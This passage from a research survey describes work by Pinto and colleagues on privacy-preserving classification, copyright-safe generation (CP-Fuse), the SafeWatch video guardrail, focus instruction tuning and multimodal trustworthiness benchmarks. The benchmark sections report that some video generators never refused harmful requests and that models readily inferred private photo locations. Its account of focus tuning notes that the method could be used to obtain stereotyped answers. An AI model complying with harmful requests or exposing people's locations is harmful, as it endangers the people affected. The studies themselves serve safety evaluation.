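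First, a network pre-trained on ImageNet turns every image, public or private, into a list of 2,048 numbers. PILLAR then finds the principal components of the public lists, the directions along which they vary most, and keeps the top few, say 40. It uses DP-SGD to train a linear classifier on each private image's position along those directions. Choosing the directions reveals nothing about the private images because this step uses only the public ones.

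The privacy guarantee covers the private images but not the public ones. Pinto and colleagues also prove that if a wide margin separates the classes and the top k directions capture most of that separation, the number of labelled private examples needed for accurate classification grows with √k. For an earlier private method it grows with √d, where d is the full number of dimensions. Going from 2,048 dimensions to 40 makes this term about seven times smaller. The privacy guarantee holds even when the data do not meet these conditions.

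On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, accuracy was 81.2% with 40 dimensions and 76.9% with all 2,048. The gain was smaller under looser privacy. At ε = 0.7, PILLAR reached 85.9%, compared with 84.9% for DP-SGD alone. Without a privacy constraint, reducing the dimensions didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy, because the classifier lost information and there was no noise to avoid.

These experiments treated 10% of the dataset as public, but 1% worked nearly as well, with an accuracy of 79.9% at ε = 0.1. Pinto and colleagues argue that CIFAR-10 is too easy a test because ImageNet contains many of the same everyday objects, so they also tried medical images. At ε = 0.1, accuracy on pneumonia X-rays rose from 65% to 83%. On photographs of skin diseases it rose only from 14% to 19%, still far too low for practical use.

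PILLAR trains only a small classifier on top of a fixed network, so it doesn't directly solve the problem for document models. In the extraction study, Pinto and colleagues consider differential privacy the obvious answer to the membership leak that their defence might create, but warn that it is hard to apply to large vision-language models without losing accuracy. There is also no formula for converting differential privacy's limit on membership inference into a limit on extraction, so they suggest tightening ε and δ by experiment until extraction stops. Tito and colleagues trained their invoice model with differential privacy and federated learning, and found that this reduced the leakage to some degree.

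### Adaptive model fusion

Differential privacy is also poorly suited to copyright, because its limit applies to a single example and a popular text may appear in the training data many times. *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that works while a language model generates text. Yang and Pinto jointly supervised the project.

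The method, CP-Fuse, starts by splitting the training data into two parts that have no copyrighted work in common. One model learns from each part. To write a text, CP-Fuse combines their probabilities for each possible next token y:

log p(y) = α log p₁(y) + β log p₂(y) + γ

The weights α and β are never negative, and γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. CP-Fuse updates the weights at every step so that the model that assigned a higher probability to the text so far has less influence.

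Suppose only the first model has memorised a story. If the output begins to follow it, the first model will assign the text a much higher probability than the second does. CP-Fuse then shifts weight to the second model, which has no particular tendency to continue the story. A common phrase can still get through because both models assign it a high probability.

Abad and colleagues prove that, after this balancing, either the text including the next token always has the same expected log-probability under both models, or the next token comes entirely from the model that assigned the preceding text a lower probability. This explains why copying should stop, but it doesn't quantify how much text the combined model can copy.

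For the experiments, the team deliberately made the models memorise their data by training them 50 times over on 3,000 examples each. They used Llama 2 for abstracts of mathematics papers and short stories, and StarCoder for Python programs. They then gave the models the start of the training examples and measured the exact matches in the output. These are the average match lengths in characters for the worst 5% of cases, on the first half of each dataset:

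| Text | Model trained on it | Model trained on the other half | CP-Fuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python programs | 1,470 | 43 | 70 |
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 | 42 | 56 |
| Stories | 1,316 | 26 | 28 |

CP-Fuse copied hardly more from the stories than a model that had not been trained on them. Abad and colleagues describe the overall reduction in copying as more than 25-fold, but for Python it was about 21-fold. An earlier method that always gives the two models equal weight left matches of 273 characters for Python and 342 for abstracts, so adjusting the weights clearly helps. Output quality hardly changed. CP-Fuse solved 47% of one set of programming problems, against 43% and 42% for the separate models, and its stories were rated as fluent as theirs.

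The method depends on keeping each protected work out of one half of the data. This is difficult for song lyrics or a famous passage that many websites quote. If both models memorise the same text, CP-Fuse has no basis for suppressing it. Abad and colleagues leave partial overlap to future work, along with tests on larger models and on real books and songs.

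## Testing and guarding multimodal models

Pinto's profile at the University of Chicago Data Science Institute lists three research aims. The first is to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and biases, especially under distribution shift. The second is to protect privacy and copyright by stopping models from leaking memorised data. The third is to limit harm to society by blocking harmful requests and steering model behaviour. The first two continue his work on calibration and data extraction, while the third is newer.

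According to the profile, Pinto is interested in multimodal systems because he believes machines could become intelligent by processing several kinds of data and interacting with other agents and environments. He reasons that people develop their intelligence in a similar way, by taking in many kinds of stimuli and interacting with each other. None of the papers below tests this belief. In the profile, he takes no position on regulation or long-term risks from AI.

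Pinto's role in these papers varied widely. He was second of four authors on SafeWatch, 19th of 25 on MMDT, and last on three student-led papers, a position that machine-learning researchers usually give to a supervisor.

### SafeWatch

A guardrail model is a separate model that checks content against a safety policy. Some earlier video guardrails were classifiers with a fixed list of forbidden categories, and they gave no reasons for their decisions. Others were general multimodal models that received pages of rules with each video. These were slow, and the order of the rules could affect how much attention the model paid to each. In *SafeWatch*, Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2024) tried to solve these problems with a model that takes a video and a set of written policies and returns a yes or no for each policy, with an explanation.

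A small network divides the video into events, and SafeWatch takes one frame from each. One frame is usually enough because unsafe behaviour tends to continue throughout an event. Frames taken at regular intervals could miss a short event.

SafeWatch processes the policies in parallel. An ordinary language model processes them in order, so earlier policies can affect how it interprets later ones. SafeWatch hides the policies from each other and gives them all the same position relative to the video, so none counts as first or last. When the team reordered the policies, the attention each received barely changed. Processing them separately also saves some computation, because the model no longer compares every word of the policies with every other word.

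Most of the computation goes into the video, however. The underlying model, InternVL2-8B, turns each frame into 256 tokens, which here are small pieces of the image. SafeWatch scores how relevant each token j is to each policy i:

relevance(i, j) = attention(i, j) / Σₖ attention(k, j)

Attention measures how strongly the model connects a policy with a token, and the sum runs over all the policies. For example, a token that shows a weapon should score high for the violence policy and low for the others. SafeWatch keeps the highest-scoring tokens for each policy and discards the rest. Chen and colleagues found that discarding up to 90% of the tokens lowered accuracy by less than one point, while discarding 99% lowered it from 72.6% to 55.9%.

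SafeWatch describes the video, gives its verdicts and then explains them. Human raters gave the explanations 8.2 out of 10, compared with 7.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 7.6 for GPT-4o. These ratings measure whether an explanation is correct and follows the policy, not whether it gives the model's actual reasons. Since the explanation comes after the verdicts, it is best read as a justification of them.

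The team trained and tested SafeWatch on a new dataset of about two million video clips, some real and some AI-generated. It covers sexual content, abuse, violence, misinformation, illegal activities and extremism, and includes harmless clips that look unsafe, to reduce false alarms. Several AI models labelled each clip by discussing it until a stronger model judged that most of them agreed, and people checked a sample from each batch. These are the results on the real videos in late 2024:

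| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Seconds per video |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.1 | 4.3 |
| InternVL2-8B, fine-tuned on the new dataset | 62.0 | 4.6 |
| SafeWatch | 72.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.4 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.5 | 8.5 |

On AI-generated videos, SafeWatch scored 72.0% and GPT-4o 44.8%, but GPT-4o had not been trained on this dataset's categories and labels. The comparison with the fine-tuned InternVL2-8B is fairer, and it shows that about three-quarters of SafeWatch's gain over the original model came from the data. The other 10.6 points came from the new design and a final round of training on pairs of better and worse answers. Reading the policies in parallel mattered most, as accuracy fell to 65.2% without it.

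The design also helped with policies that were new to the model. On child safety, firearms and road accidents, which the training data did not cover, SafeWatch averaged 82.7%, GPT-4o 76.6% and the fine-tuned InternVL2-8B 71.8%. SafeWatch did worse when familiar policies changed. Its accuracy fell to 64.7% when the team reordered and reworded them, and to 64.5% when the team declared one subcategory safe. Both scores were still more than 20 points above GPT-4o's, but a platform that often revises its rules would need to retest the model after each revision. Researchers have since built guardrails that check text, images, video and audio with a single model.

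### Focus instruction tuning

A guardrail checks content from outside the model that produces it, but developers can also train the model itself to follow instructions about which information to use. *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (Lamb, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, called focus instruction tuning. Pinto and Adam Davies came up with the idea and helped advise the project, and Tom Lamb developed the method and ran all the experiments.

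Like the image classifiers in Pinto's earlier work, language models can rely on misleading clues. In one dataset of film reviews, the name "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive reviews, so a model can learn to treat the name itself as praise.

One of the team's examples is a passage about an engineering interview with a man and a woman, followed by a question about which of them asked something technical. Suppose the passage shows that it was the woman. A model that relies on stereotypes may still answer "the man". In focus instruction tuning, the model sees passages like this with different instructions, and the answer it should learn depends on the instruction:

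- With no focus instruction, or when told to ignore gender or to focus on the passage's content, it should answer "the woman".
- When told to focus on gender, it should answer "the man".

Training minimises −log p(target answer | task, focus instruction, passage), the usual loss for language models with the focus instruction added. The target is sometimes the stereotyped answer, because if it were always the right answer, the model could do well in training without using the focus instruction.

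The team tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. In one experiment, the models had to decide how two sentences were logically related, in test sets where the text's genre, such as fiction or travel, was often linked to a particular answer. On genres missing from the training data, they were more than 80% accurate when told to ignore the genre or to focus on the logical relation. They did badly when told to go by the genre, which was expected because they had never learned which answers went with the new genres.

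A second experiment used questions about social stereotypes. The team trained the models on six kinds of bias and tested them on those six and three others. The models followed the instructions about equally well on both sets, which suggests that they had learned something general about ignoring a feature. The method reduced bias about as well as techniques designed only for that purpose.

The evidence on whether the training harmed other abilities is mixed. GPT-4o's ratings of how well the models followed ordinary instructions hardly changed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, Llama's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the test could show little loss of ability in this set-up.

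Developers also have to identify the misleading features and label their training data accordingly. Overlapping features were harder to separate. Most of the experiments used classification or multiple-choice questions. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to make a model biased, though they note that ordinary fine-tuning on biased data already allows this. Focus instruction tuning makes such misuse easier in one respect, because a user of the finished model can get stereotyped answers just by asking for them.

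### Trustworthiness tests

Pinto also contributed to several tests of what multimodal models get wrong. The test scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do much better or have different weaknesses.

In *MMDT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested image generators and models that answer questions about images. They measured safety, hallucination, fairness, privacy, and robustness to both deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs. No model averaged 50% on the hallucination questions, and GPT-4o scored 44.6%. These averages are a poor guide to everyday use, because the team picked questions that were hard for three other models. In a privacy test using recent street photographs that the team had collected, GPT-4o named the right country 98% of the time, the right city 60% and the right US postal code 27%. The models rarely refused to guess a location.

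Potter and colleagues extended this work to video in *VMDT*, for which Pinto was seventh of 14 authors. They tested seven video generators and 19 models that answer questions about videos. Part of the safety test used clips from the SafeWatch dataset. In November 2025, the best generator scored 70.1 out of 100 and the best question-answering model scored 72.7, averaged over five areas. None of the four open-source generators refused any harmful request.

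Among the models that answer questions, larger ones hallucinated less and were harder to fool with altered videos, but they also showed stronger social biases and were better at identifying where a driving scene was filmed. Potter and colleagues count this last ability as a privacy risk, and it is one, but it is also a sign of broader knowledge about the world. Safety had no clear relationship with size, so developers can't expect to improve it just by making models larger.

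### Shapes, role-play and physics

In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Hemmat, Davies and colleagues tested whether vision-language models can recognise a shape when the objects in a scene form its outline. They gave an image generator a silhouette (of a letter or an animal, for example) and a description such as "medieval village". The result looks like an ordinary village until the viewer notices the shape in the arrangement of its parts. Summarising the paper, Hemmat (2024) reports that people were almost always right, while the best models scored below 40% without worked examples. Pinto was the last of seven authors.

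The weakness extended beyond hidden pictures. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), models had to match identical shapes shown in different orientations, colours, textures or surroundings. Models from the GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families did significantly worse than people, and had particular difficulty with abstract shapes that didn't resemble a familiar object.

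The July 2025 role-playing study by Mannekote and colleagues matters to social scientists who use language models to simulate people in experiments. The team used the Trust Game, in which a player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent is tripled, and the second player chooses how much to return. The team asked each model how traits such as age or openness would affect the amount sent, and then had it play 50 characters.

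The models' answers often didn't match how they then played. When asked how age affects trust in general, Llama 3.1 70B ranked the age groups in exactly the reverse order of how generously it then played them, though its ranking for openness matched its play exactly. Reminding the models of their own beliefs before they played made both Llama models more consistent but Gemma 2 27B less so. These correlations are rough, because each trait has only a few levels and a small change in the amounts can reverse a ranking. Still, they give researchers good reason to check a model's behaviour directly before using it in place of human subjects.

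For *LikePhys*, published in October 2025, Yuan and colleagues made pairs of computer-animated videos that looked alike, except that one broke a physical law. For instance, a ball might bounce normally in one video and gain energy from the bounce in the other. The researchers added noise to both videos and measured how well different video generators could predict it. A generator usually predicts the noise better for videos to which it assigns a higher probability, so it should do better on the physically possible one.

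The best of the 12 generators, Hunyuan T2V, preferred the impossible video in 43.6% of pairs, compared with 50% for random choice. Larger models generally did better. Results varied widely between scenes. With waving cloth, several generators preferred the impossible version more than 80% of the time. Ignorance of physics alone would produce a rate near 50%, so something else must have affected these results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that impossible motion may sometimes be visually simpler and therefore easier to model.

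The ranking of the generators correlated moderately (0.44) with people's ratings of how realistic the videos were. The best of three existing automatic judges reached 0.39, so the improvement was small. The test also requires access to a generator's noise predictions, so only their developers can run it on closed models. Pinto was third of the eight authors.
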